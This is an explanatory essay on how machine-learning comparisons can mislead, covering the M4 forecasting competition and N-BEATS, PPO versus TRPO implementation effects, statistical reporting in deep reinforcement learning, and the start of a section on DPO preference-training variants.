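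The ranking combined two measures of error. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) expresses each error as a percentage of the average of the forecast and the true value. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the average error by the error of a forecast that copies the value from one season earlier. M4 compared both with the errors of Naïve2, a simple method that repeats the last value after adjusting for the season:

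OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naïve2 + MASE / MASE of Naïve2)

Naïve2 therefore has an overall weighted average (OWA) of 1, and lower is better. A method whose two errors are 90% and 80% of Naïve2's has an OWA of 0.85. A harder benchmark, Comb, averages three versions of exponential smoothing, a classical technique that forecasts from a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent ones.

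Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, count 49 submissions, from individuals, university groups and companies such as Uber. With the organizers' own benchmarks, Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M4 Competition*, compared 61 methods. Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues (2019), in *N-BEATS*, list the best entry of each type:

| Entry | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
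| 1st: exponential smoothing mixed with a recurrent network | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| 2nd: statistical forecasts, weighted by machine learning | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| 3rd: weighted combination of statistical forecasts | 11.845 | 0.841 |
| Best purely statistical model | 11.986 | 0.861 |
| 23rd: best pure machine-learning entry | 12.894 | 0.915 |

### How the organizers read the ranking

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *The M4 Competition*, reported that the six pure machine-learning entries "performed poorly". None beat Comb, and only one beat Naïve2. Of the 17 most accurate methods, 12 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The biggest surprise was the winner, a "hybrid" of statistics and machine learning with an sMAPE almost 10% below Comb's. They concluded that "hybrid approaches and combinations of method are the way forward", a passage that Oreshkin and colleagues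 quote. Makridakis and Smyl (2018) made the same recommendation to managers in *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*.

The organizers registered ten predictions two and a half months before the competition ended, as they describe in *Predicting/hypothesizing the findings of the M4 Competition* (2020). One was that machine-learning methods would generally be no more accurate than statistical ones. Registering a prediction protects against hindsight, but the prediction can still come true because of who entered the competition.

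Six entries are also a small sample. They finished 23rd, 37th, 38th, 48th, 54th and 57th out of 60. A Mann-Whitney test on those ranks gives a p-value of about 0.07, and even that result assumes the entries are random draws from all forecasting programs of their type.

The categories are doubtful too. Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, report that a group of Amazon researchers objected that "statistical" and "machine learning" don't divide methods objectively, since each of the top two entries contains both. The pure entries also left out an important part of machine learning. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, wrote that no participant had used a deep-learning forecasting model, "making therefore an assessment impossible". They presumably meant a model without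 statistical parts, because the winner contained a deep network.

### The winning entry, part by part

Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, wrote the winning program. Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes it as a mixture of the two techniques in one trainable system. For a monthly series it works roughly as follows:

1. Exponential smoothing estimates the current level of the series and its seasonal pattern, using smoothing parameters specific to that series.
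2. The program divides recent values by the level and the seasonal factors, which puts large and small series on the same scale.
3. A recurrent network, trained on many series at once, predicts how the rescaled series will continue.
4. The program multiplies the prediction by the level and the seasonal factors to return to the original units.

Training adjusted the smoothing parameters and the network's weights together. The entry also averaged the forecasts of several networks, gave each network the type of series (such as finance or industry) as an input, and used different network designs for different forecast horizons.

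Any of these choices could account for the win. Five of them are the smoothing formulas, the recurrent network, training across series, averaging, and the separate designs. Including or leaving out each of these five gives 2⁵ = 32 possible programs, and the competition scored one. Removing each part on its own would take only five more programs, but each would need fresh tuning and several seeds.

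Before M4, Smyl (2017) reported a test of one design choice in slides for a forecasting symposium, using monthly data from the previous competition, M3. An ensemble of networks that specialized in different series had an sMAPE of 13.99, compared with 14.35 for an ensemble without specialization. Specialization reduced the error by 2.5%, and Smyl's lead over the runner-up in M4 was 3.0%. The data and networks were different in M4, so the gain may not carry over, but a decision about how to train and combine networks can change accuracy by nearly as much as the winning margin. The specialized networks still did worse than M3's winner, a simple statistical method called Theta, which had an sMAPE of 13.89.

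Comparing Smyl's entry with the runner-up doesn't isolate the cause either. The runner-up combined forecasts from several statistical methods, weighting them with gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The two entries use different forecasting formulas and learning algorithms, but both learn from many series at once. This approach is called cross-learning, whereas forecasters traditionally fitted a separate model to each series. Cross-learning may therefore explain more of the entries' success than the hybrid design does, but the ranking can't separate the two effects.

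Even Smyl's first place is less clear-cut than the OWA suggests. Petropoulos and Makridakis report that the top five entries did not differ significantly on a test that ranks the methods on each series and compares their average ranks. *Forecasting with high frequency data* (Hong, 2020) reports that rankings also changed notably between yearly, monthly and hourly data. A team from Oxford did best on the hourly series, and the makers of the program Forecast Pro did best on the weekly ones. Monthly series made up almost half of the data, so a different mix could have changed the overall order.

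### A pure neural network beats the winner

Oreshkin and colleagues set out to test whether a network needs statistical help at all. Their network, N-BEATS, is a chain of blocks made of ordinary fully connected layers. Each block receives a stretch of the series and produces two outputs, a forecast and a reconstruction of its input. The next block receives whatever the reconstruction missed:

input to block ℓ = input to block ℓ−1 − reconstruction by block ℓ−1

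The final forecast is the sum of the blocks' forecasts. The generic version has no components designed for trends or seasons.

On M4's test data, this version had an OWA of 0.797. Combining it with a second version, which has explicit trend and seasonal parts, lowered the OWA to 0.795, against Smyl's 0.821. The improvement over Smyl is 3.2% in OWA and 2.1% in sMAPE. N-BEATS's OWA lead over Smyl (0.026) is larger than Smyl's lead over the runner-up (0.017).

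A single counterexample refutes a claim of impossibility. N-BEATS shows that a pure network can beat the best hybrid in M4, so the poor results of the six pure entries did not reveal a limit of machine learning. It also weakens the argument that hybrids are the way forward, at least if that argument means that a network needs exponential smoothing to forecast well.

Oreshkin and colleagues' result does not show that pure networks are generally better than hybrids. They published in May 2019, ten months after the organizers released the test data, whereas Smyl had to submit without seeing any test results. They knew the winning score and designs, and they used an ensemble because they knew every top entry had used one. They chose their hyperparameters properly, on the last stretch of each training series, but no outsider can check how knowledge of the results shaped the design. Petropoulos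 and Makridakis describe the same risk for M3, whose test values had been public for almost 20 years. They believe that newer methods tend to overfit that data and that some researchers chose settings to suit the known answers.

Some evidence suggests that N-BEATS was not overfitted to M4's test data. It used the same architecture for every forecast horizon, and it also beat the best published results on M3 and on a collection of tourism series. Those test sets were public too, but a design that only suited M4 would be unlikely to lead on all three.

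The organizers' finding about combinations also holds. Oreshkin and colleagues combined 180 networks that differed in loss function (three choices), input length (six) and random starting weights. Each took between 30 minutes and 2 hours to train on a graphics processor, so the full set needed 90 to 360 hours. Few entrants in 2018 would have used that much computing time on a pure network that they expected to lose.

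Makridakis and colleagues later tested deep learning themselves by training 50 networks of each of four types on the M3 data and combining their forecasts. These ensembles beat most standard statistical and machine-learning methods, particularly on monthly series and at long horizons, but took far more computing time. After this experiment, which M4 had lacked, the organizers revised their view of machine learning.

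### M5 and a different kind of data

The next competition, M5, seemed to reverse the verdict. *M5 accuracy competition* reports that it covered 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart and required entrants to submit 30,490 forecasts. The winner averaged forecasts from LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees, and many other leading entries also used LightGBM.

The data and the entrants also changed between M4 and M5, so this doesn't show that machine learning overtook statistics in two years either. M4 excluded series with stretches of zero sales, which are common for individual products in a shop. M5 included them, along with prices and calendar events that a decision tree can easily use as inputs. M5 also ran on Kaggle, a data-science contest website where regular competitors already had years of practice with boosted trees.

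Bojer and Meldgaard anticipated this result before M5 began. They reviewed six earlier Kaggle forecasting contests and found that boosted trees did well and that models trained across many series tended to beat models of single series. In four, more than 98% of the series had periods with no sales or visits. They suggested that these contests might foreshadow M5, whereas anyone who relied on M4's ranking would have expected pure machine learning to struggle.

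### Entrants are not a random sample

Measuring the average effect of a method takes a sample of what competent people can do with it. Competitions collect something else, because entrants choose their own methods, and the choice depends on their training, their employer and their expectations of what will win. If skill and effort add to a method's effect, the average gap between two groups of entries is

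observed gap = method effect + gap in the teams' skill and effort

Suppose two methods are equally good, and with either one a skilled team's error is one point lower than an unskilled team's. If 80% of the teams using the first method are skilled, but 20% of those using the second are, the first will appear 0.6 points better on average. Adding more entrants in the same proportions would not remove this gap.

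Comparing only the best entry from each group also favors larger groups, because a group with 40 entries has more chances to include an exceptional team than a group with six. Several similar entries near the top are not independent confirmations. *Correlation analysis of forecasting methods* (2020) found that the top ten M4 methods made similar errors, largely because many combined the same well-known techniques.

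The best evidence that skill mattered comes from the organizers. In *The M4 competition*, Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) attribute the gains in accuracy above all to a "new breed of forecasters" who work full time and write their own advanced programs, ahead of advances in machine learning and faster computers. They also mention a participant who ran five home computers almost constantly for four and a half months to choose a method. If they are right about the forecasters, the ranking partly measures the skill of the people who used each method.

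An experiment could break this link by assigning methods to teams at random, though few experts would agree to spend months on a method they distrust. In some later contests, such as AlgoPerf and the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants submit the training method itself.

### What the competition did establish

Petropoulos and Makridakis compare competitions to laboratory experiments, which also simplify reality to learn from it. The comparison holds for the scoring, because every entrant forecast the same hidden values and nobody could adjust a method after seeing the answers. That is an advantage over papers whose authors run both their own method and its rivals. Such papers also often contain half-hearted baselines, which a competition avoids by letting specialists enter their favourite methods. The comparison fails for the choice of methods, which a laboratory would control but M4 left to the entrants.

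M4 therefore gives strong evidence about particular programs. Smyl's program had a 9.4% lower sMAPE than Comb, and with 100,000 series, that difference is not due to the chance selection of test items. Sixteen submissions beat Comb, which disproved the general claim, suggested by Makridakis's studies since 1979, that complex methods were no more accurate than simple ones. The organizers reproduced the results of almost half of the submissions, including the top nine, and published their code, so other researchers can run the missing ablations.

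In *Learning from Forecasting Competitions*, Fildes (2020) recommends that a company choosing a forecasting method use M4 to draw up a shortlist, then compare the shortlisted methods on its own data. A standard exponential smoothing method had an error (sMAPE) of 1.7% on one group of M4's daily series but 11.1% on daily data from a retail study. Fildes adds that the accuracy of machine learning depends heavily on how the user prepares the data, so the same method can do well for one team and badly for another.

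### Long-term forecasting without a champion

More recent forecasting research has moved from competitions to shared benchmarks, where researchers who propose a new network run the comparison themselves. This removes some differences between teams but lets the researchers choose the datasets, settings and competing models. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) examined five networks that had led a popular benchmark. The team tuned each with the same budget of 40 trials, retrained it with three seeds and tested it on 14 datasets, training more than 3,500 networks in all.

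The table compares the share of tests each network won in its original paper with its results in the new experiment. Errors are mean squared errors, and five equally good networks would each get an average rank of 3.

| Network | Wins in its own paper | New average rank | New average error | New average error without one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 3.21 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 2.93 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
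| TimeMixer | 93.8% | 3.00 | 2,408 | – |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 2.93 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 2.93 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

TimeMixer's huge average comes from failed training on one dataset of exchange rates. iTransformer's large apparent lead over the remaining models comes almost entirely from MotorImagery, a dataset of brain signals that the last column leaves out. On six of the datasets, the winner was TimeXer, DLinear or iTransformer, depending on which of the four standard forecast horizons was dropped.

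Tuning could make more difference than a new architecture. On a weather dataset, tuning cut the error of DLinear, the simplest of the five, by 15%. An earlier comparison had given every network the same short input of 96 time steps for fairness, although DLinear's creators had warned that it needs at least 336.

Brigato and colleagues also built a network, iPatch, to show how easily one could present a new model as the best. It had the best average rank of the six. But the Friedman test, which checks whether average ranks across datasets differ by more than chance would produce, gave p = 0.95. This result undermines the original claims of near-total dominance, though it can't prove that the networks are equally good, because with only 14 datasets the test would miss small differences.

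Their one positive finding, that iPatch significantly outperforms iTransformer, is weaker than they suggest. iPatch won on 11 of 14 datasets, for which they report p = 0.05, but an exact two-sided calculation gives 0.057. Six networks also make 15 pairs, so one result this extreme would be unsurprising even if all the networks were equally good.

The journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the comparison to eight networks and reaches the same conclusion. The word "supervised" in its title limits the claim to networks trained for the task at hand. Pretrained forecasters learn from a large collection of series and can then forecast new ones without further training. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* found that a carefully tuned linear regression beat iTransformer and one pretrained forecaster,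 Chronos Base. This result covers only one pretrained model, on benchmarks that may be too easy, so it does not establish how good pretraining is as a method.

*Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) examines which components are responsible for differences in accuracy. It finds that choices often dismissed as implementation details can matter more than the type of layer that processes the sequence, which is usually what a new paper advertises. One such choice is whether all series share one set of weights or each has its own parameters. Smyl's program did both, sharing network weights across series and using separate smoothing parameters for each.

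## PPO against TRPO: a gain that came from the code around the algorithm

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode, such as one game. The agent generates its own training data by acting, so a small early difference between two runs can lead to very different data.

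Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the successor to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), and developers later adopted it for training language models. PPO scored higher than TRPO, and an experiment published in 2020 traced most of the gain to small additions in PPO's code that the TRPO baseline lacked. Researchers had widely credited the gain to PPO's new rule for updating the policy.

### Two ways to limit an update

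Both methods collect experience with the current policy and use it to estimate the advantage of each action, meaning how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. They then make actions with a positive advantage more likely. The estimates are reliable only near the policy that collected the data, so a large update can ruin a good policy. Both methods track the change with a ratio:

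r = probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put an explicit limit on each update:

maximize the average of r × A, subject to average KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

Here A is the advantage, KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and δ is the limit. The theory requires a limit in every state, but that creates too many constraints to solve, so TRPO limits the average KL divergence over states. Each update still takes a lot of computation.

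Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the constraint and changed the objective instead:

maximize the average of min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Suppose ε is 0.2, so the range is 0.8 to 1.2, and an action has an advantage of +2 and an old probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% gives a ratio of 1.2 and an objective of 2.4. Raising it to 15% still gives 2.4, so the objective doesn't reward going past 12%. If the advantage is −2, a ratio of 1.5 gives −3, because the objective uses the lower of the clipped value, −2.4, and the unclipped value, −3. Training can therefore still reverse a harmful change. An ordinary optimizer can handle this objective, which makes PPO much simpler to program than TRPO, regardless of how either performs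 on benchmarks.

The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each. On a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39. In a separate comparison, PPO beat TRPO and several other methods on almost all the tasks. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) reports that people widely credited clipping for PPO's improvement over TRPO.

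Neither experiment establishes this. The first did not include TRPO, and it tuned only the clipping and penalty settings. A learning rate that works with clipping may be far too high without it. The second compared two complete methods, so any other difference between their programs is a confound.

### Nine additions in the code

Engstrom and colleagues read the standard implementation of PPO, in OpenAI's Baselines repository, and found nine additions that the PPO paper barely described or left out:

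- **Value clipping** limits how far an update moves the predictions of the value network, which estimates future reward.
- **Reward scaling** divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted total.
- **Orthogonal initialization** replaces the default starting weights, with a different scale for each layer.
- **Learning-rate annealing** lowers the learning rate during training on some tasks.
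- **Reward clipping** keeps rewards within a range such as −5 to 5.
- **Observation normalization** gives the agent's inputs a mean of zero and a variance of one.
- **Observation clipping** keeps those inputs within a range, usually −10 to 10.
- **Hyperbolic tangent activations** determine how each layer of the networks transforms its input.
- **Gradient clipping** caps the overall size of the gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights.

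A programmer could add almost all of these to TRPO with little or no adaptation, so they are separate components from PPO's update rule.

The team began by testing every on-off combination of the first four additions, 16 versions of PPO in all. They trained each version on two simulated walking tasks, with five seeds at each of several learning rates, and kept the best learning rate. Reward scaling, annealing and initialization each had a significant effect, and PPO needed all three to reach its highest reward. Testing all nine additions this way would have taken 512 versions, and the team did not have the computing resources for that.

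### The two-by-two calculation

The main experiment used a factorial design, testing each of the two update rules with and without the additions. The tasks were Walker2d, Hopper and Humanoid, in which a simulated two-legged, one-legged or human-shaped body learns to move forward. The team trained at least 80 agents for each average in the table.

| Task | TRPO, no additions | PPO, no additions | TRPO with additions | PPO with additions |
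|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 2,735 | 3,050 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,142 | 2,466 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 674 | 1,030 | 806 |

The usual comparison uses only the first and last columns, which differ in both components. On Walker2d, PPO leads by 501 points. The other two columns let us divide that lead between the components.

On Walker2d, changing the update rule from TRPO's to PPO's costs 56 points without the additions and gains 242 with them:

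effect of the update rule = (−56 + 242) / 2 = 93

The additions gain 259 points with TRPO's update rule and 557 with PPO's:

effect of the code = (259 + 557) / 2 = 408

The two average effects add up to the full lead of 501. The interaction is the amount by which the code's effect depends on the update rule:

interaction = 557 − 259 = 298

The next table repeats the calculation for all three tasks. The margins combine the paper's 95% confidence intervals, treating the four groups of agents as independent.

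| Task | PPO's lead over TRPO | Effect of update rule | Effect of code | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 501 | 93 ± 109 | 408 ± 109 | 298 ± 219 |
| Hopper | 470 | 73 ± 110 | 397 ± 110 | −52 ± 221 |
| Humanoid | 220 | −68 ± 30 | 288 ± 30 | −312 ± 60 |

The code around the algorithm accounts for more than 80% of PPO's lead over TRPO on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid, PPO's update rule lowers the score on average, so the code accounts for more than the whole lead.

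That average is misleading by itself. On Humanoid, PPO's update rule scores 88 points higher than TRPO's without the additions and 224 points lower with them. Engstrom and colleagues summarize the update rule's effect by the larger of the two differences, ignoring its sign, so their figure of 224 for Humanoid doesn't show that TRPO's rule did better. Their claim that the update rule does not seem to matter significantly once the additions are fixed is too strong, because the two rules' confidence intervals don't overlap on Humanoid, with or without the additions, or on Walker2d with them. The update rule does matter, but which rule is better depends on the task and the code.

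TRPO's 224-point lead on Humanoid may partly reflect better tuning. The team searched for the best configuration of the additions for TRPO but gave PPO the standard one. They also gave TRPO a new schedule for its KL limit, as a counterpart to annealing. Tuning is less of a problem in the comparison of PPO with and without the additions, because the searches were similar. In that comparison, the additions raised PPO's score by 557, 371 and 132 points.

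The error margins account for variation between trained agents, but not for luck in the hyperparameter search. Three simulated walking tasks are also a narrow sample. The experiment refutes the claim that clipping explains PPO's lead on these benchmarks, but it can't show how much clipping contributes on other tasks.

### PPO without clipping

The team also removed clipping from PPO and retuned the rest. This version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, compared with 3,292 for standard PPO, 2,371 on Hopper, compared with 2,513, and 831 on Humanoid, compared with 806. These scores support Engstrom and colleagues' conclusion that good performance doesn't require clipping, although the 425-point drop on Walker2d suggests that clipping can still help.

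None of these scores resembles the collapse to −0.39 in the original paper. Retuning may explain much of the difference. The tuned learning rates for the unclipped policy were 5 to 7.5 times lower than those for standard PPO, so smaller steps probably helped limit changes to the policy, as clipping normally does.

Clipping also failed to keep the ratio within its limits. At the start of each update, the new and old policies are identical and every ratio is 1, so the first step is the same as without clipping and can carry the ratio well past the limit. Clipping then stops rewarding further movement in that direction, but it doesn't pull the ratio back. On Humanoid, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit whether or not PPO had the additions.

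The KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, but without the additions it tended to rise during training, while with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell. The supposedly minor code therefore affected how far each update moved the policy, which the update rule was meant to control.

### What one-at-a-time ablations miss

Most ablations start from the complete method and remove one part at a time. On Humanoid, such a study would start from PPO's 806 points. Removing the additions lowers the score by 132, and replacing the update rule with TRPO's raises it by 224. If the two effects were independent, making both changes would give

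806 − 132 + 224 = 898

The actual score for TRPO without the additions was 586, 312 points lower than predicted. That gap is the interaction, and the one-at-a-time study cannot reveal it because it does not include TRPO without the additions. The study's estimate of the gain from the code would also be 132 points, although the same additions gained 444 points with TRPO.

An ablation can be more misleading when two parts do the same job. Suppose a method scores 60 with neither of two normalization steps, and 70 with either one or both. Removing one step leaves the score at 70, so each step looks useless, but removing both lowers the score by 10 points. If the steps instead work only together, removing either one lowers the score by 10 points. Adding those two losses would give 20 points, twice the steps' joint contribution.

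Which method scores higher can also depend on the settings. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, enlarged the policy network from two layers of 64 units to layers of 400 and 300. On Hopper, PPO fell from 2,790 points to 61, while the original TRPO program rose from 2,674 to 2,980. A researcher who tested only the small network would find the methods about equal and miss TRPO's large lead with the bigger one. Henderson and colleagues suggest that PPO may need a different learning rate or clipping range with the larger network, so the drop may be due to poor tuning.

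A full factorial design covers all such combinations, but each added part doubles the number of versions to train. Engstrom and colleagues kept the main experiment to four versions by treating all the additions as one component. Those four versions were enough to test the claim about clipping, but they can't show how much each of the nine additions contributed.

### Identical runs and different codebases

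Henderson and colleagues had already shown that reinforcement learning results could differ even when the method stayed the same. They trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, another simulated running task, varying only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves were clearly different, with a t-test averaged over training giving t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

This shows that five runs per method could produce a convincing but false difference. It doesn't show how often that happens, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways. Islam and colleagues ran an earlier version of the experiment in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) to learn whether such a split was possible. Measuring the rate takes many comparisons, like the 50,000 pairs that Reimers and Gurevych trained for named-entity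 recognition.

Henderson and colleagues also compared three programs described as implementations of TRPO, using the same hyperparameters for each. PPO scored 2,201 on HalfCheetah and 2,790 on Hopper. The table shows each program's average over five runs and PPO's lead over it.

| TRPO program | HalfCheetah | PPO's lead | Hopper | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1,939 | 262 | 2,674 | 116 |
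| rllab | 834 | 1,367 | 1,303 | 1,487 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 205 | 1,996 | 2,828 | −38 |

On HalfCheetah, PPO's lead over the original TRPO code is smaller than its standard error of about 350 points, while its lead over the Baselines version of TRPO is very large. According to Henderson and colleagues, the 2017 PPO paper used the Baselines version for its TRPO results. They recommend checking that a baseline matches the results of its original code before comparing other methods with it.

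### Atari rankings with error bars

A second criticism concerned the number of runs. Researchers often compare agents on dozens of Atari games, and training on that many takes a lot of computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers typically did 3 to 10 runs per game, and that most papers gave only a single average or median, with no measure of uncertainty.

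"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tested how much results vary when each method is trained only a few times. It used Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows each agent only two to three hours of play. The study trained five published methods 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs and treated each set as the results of a new paper. The median score varied so much that the published ranking of two methods, DER and OTR, was probably reversed. Reliable medians would have required 50 to 100 runs per game.

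Another ranking was wrong because of a difference in scoring. A method called CURL had a higher published score than DER, but CURL's evaluation used a maximum over several scores, whereas the standard procedure uses the agent's performance at the end of training. DER did far better than CURL's published result when the team scored it CURL's way, and it also did better than CURL when they scored both the standard way.

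Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range instead of a single number. Their stratified bootstrap resamples the training runs separately within each game, recalculates the overall score, and repeats this many times to get a 95% interval. Unlike a bootstrap over test items, it measures training noise, but with only three runs its intervals tend to be too narrow.

They also recommend a different summary, the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose eight scores, with human performance set at 1, are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2 and 50. Their mean is 6.8, almost entirely because of the last score. Their interquartile mean, the average of the middle four, is 0.5. Scores this extreme occur in practice, as two leading methods scored more than 50 times the human level on the game James Bond.

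These tools cast doubt on several accepted improvements. On the longer Atari benchmark, M-IQN had a higher reported median than the earlier method Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped considerably. The intervals for C51 and DQN, the 2015 method that first combined deep networks with Atari, also overlapped considerably once DQN used a newer optimizer. The ranking of the methods also depended on whether the summary was the median or the interquartile mean. On Procgen, a set of 16 other games, the chance that a new method would beat the one it was reported to improve on was often only 50% to 70%.

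Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, and Agarwal and colleagues advise calculating an interval for the difference between them. The choice of summary statistic also depends on the question. A method that improves only on the hardest games may barely raise the interquartile mean, because most of its improved scores could still fall in the bottom quarter, which that mean discards.

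### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Reporting has improved in at least some recent work. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe bootstrapped intervals for the interquartile mean as one of the most popular measures of uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses them for Atari results. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) goes further by using 50 matched seeds for every variant and reporting intervals for the paired differences. These examples can't show how common good practice is, and small numbers of runs remain a problem. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, three seeds were too few to rank the methods. The average margin of error was about 40% of the score with three seeds and 22% with five.

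The popular interval also doesn't show how often a training run fails, which matters to anyone who has to train an agent. Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and another method, SAC, 100 times each on 59 control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, 30% of PPO runs failed. An interquartile mean of those 100 runs would discard 25 of the 30 failures. Adding runs narrows the interval around that mean but doesn't change the chance that the next run fails. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

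Pablo Samuel Castro, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with Agarwal, now wants less emphasis on overall scores. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), he shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of Atari games, even when researchers report the recommended intervals, and he advises analysing each game separately. Researchers often use different subsets of the games to save computing time, so the choice can affect published claims.

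The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now covers the problem of code differences, teaching that "the implementation is part of the algorithm" and citing Engstrom and colleagues. Practice has been slower to change. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found 23 papers from 2017 to 2024 that treated different implementations of a method as equivalent.

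They tested that assumption by training five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with five runs per game and the same hyperparameters. Three implementations beat human performance in half of their runs, while the other two did so in less than 15%. Even the three better ones differed significantly from one another on nine games, when chance alone would produce about three such results in 56 tests. One cause was that Baselines had a higher limit on game length than the other two. Giving all three the same limit removed the differences on three of the nine games. On Atlantis, this change cut the Baselines score from about 2.1 million to 850,000, close to the other two.

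Hundal and colleagues then repeated three experiments from the 2017 study by Islam and colleagues, using a different implementation of the same method, DDPG. Two of the three conclusions changed. The original study found that one network size and one reward scale worked best, but in the other implementation at least one other size and at least one other scale worked equally well.

Some of these differences come from defaults that researchers may never notice. Castro notes that two common software libraries end a training episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over. This setting alone can change DQN's score substantially. A researcher who takes the baseline from one library and builds a new method in another may therefore repeat the mistake in the original comparison of PPO and TRPO.

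Unequal tuning is still a problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers agents that learn from recorded data, found that tuning could substantially improve published baselines and change their ranking. It recommends 25 to 50 tuning trials per method as a practical compromise, although rankings on continuous-control tasks can still change with more trials. The project provides tuned baselines and their settings for download, so a team can compare a new method with a strong competitor without repeating the whole tuning search.

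## Preference-training losses: variants of DPO under one pipeline

PPO, a reinforcement learning method, requires a reward for each answer the language model gives. Developers usually derive that reward from people's judgements of which answers are better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on those judgements, without reinforcement learning. Researchers have since published more than 20 variants of DPO, often reporting that a new loss function beats the old one.

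The variants often differed from DPO in more than the loss. Some merged two training stages into one, and some lacked a setting that users of DPO could tune. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses using the same training stages and comparable settings, and most of the reported advantages over DPO disappeared.

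### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to any complete answer. After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training comes next. Each training item is a prompt with two answers, and a person or another model has marked one as preferred (w, for winner) and the other as rejected (l, for loser).

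The usual theory, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer a numerical reward and turns the difference into a probability:

probability that w beats l = σ(reward of w − reward of l)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The classical approach trains a separate reward model on the pairs. PPO then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly under the reward model, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a reference model, usually the one from the SFT stage.

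Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The language model that best balances reward against the penalty has a known form:

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(reward of y / β) / Z

P(y) and P_ref(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to answer y. Z depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward gives

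reward of y = β × log(P(y) / P_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Both answers in a pair share the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. Training then minimizes

DPO loss = −log σ( β × log(P(w) / P_ref(w)) − β × log(P(l) / P_ref(l)) )

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, widening the gap between them by 5. With β = 1, the loss is −log σ(5) = 0.007, so this pair has little further effect on training. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47, and training continues to widen the gap. A low β therefore lets the model move further from the reference, and a badly chosen β can make DPO look like a poor method.

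### What SimPO, ORPO and ASFT change

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, objected that DPO's reward doesn't match how a model writes. A model tends to produce answers to which it gives a high probability, whatever the reference model thinks of them. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs. Their method, SimPO, drops the reference model and uses L(y), the average log-probability per token of answer y:

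SimPO loss = −log σ( β × L(w) − β × L(l) − γ )

The margin γ requires the preferred answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens matters because their sum falls as an answer gets longer.

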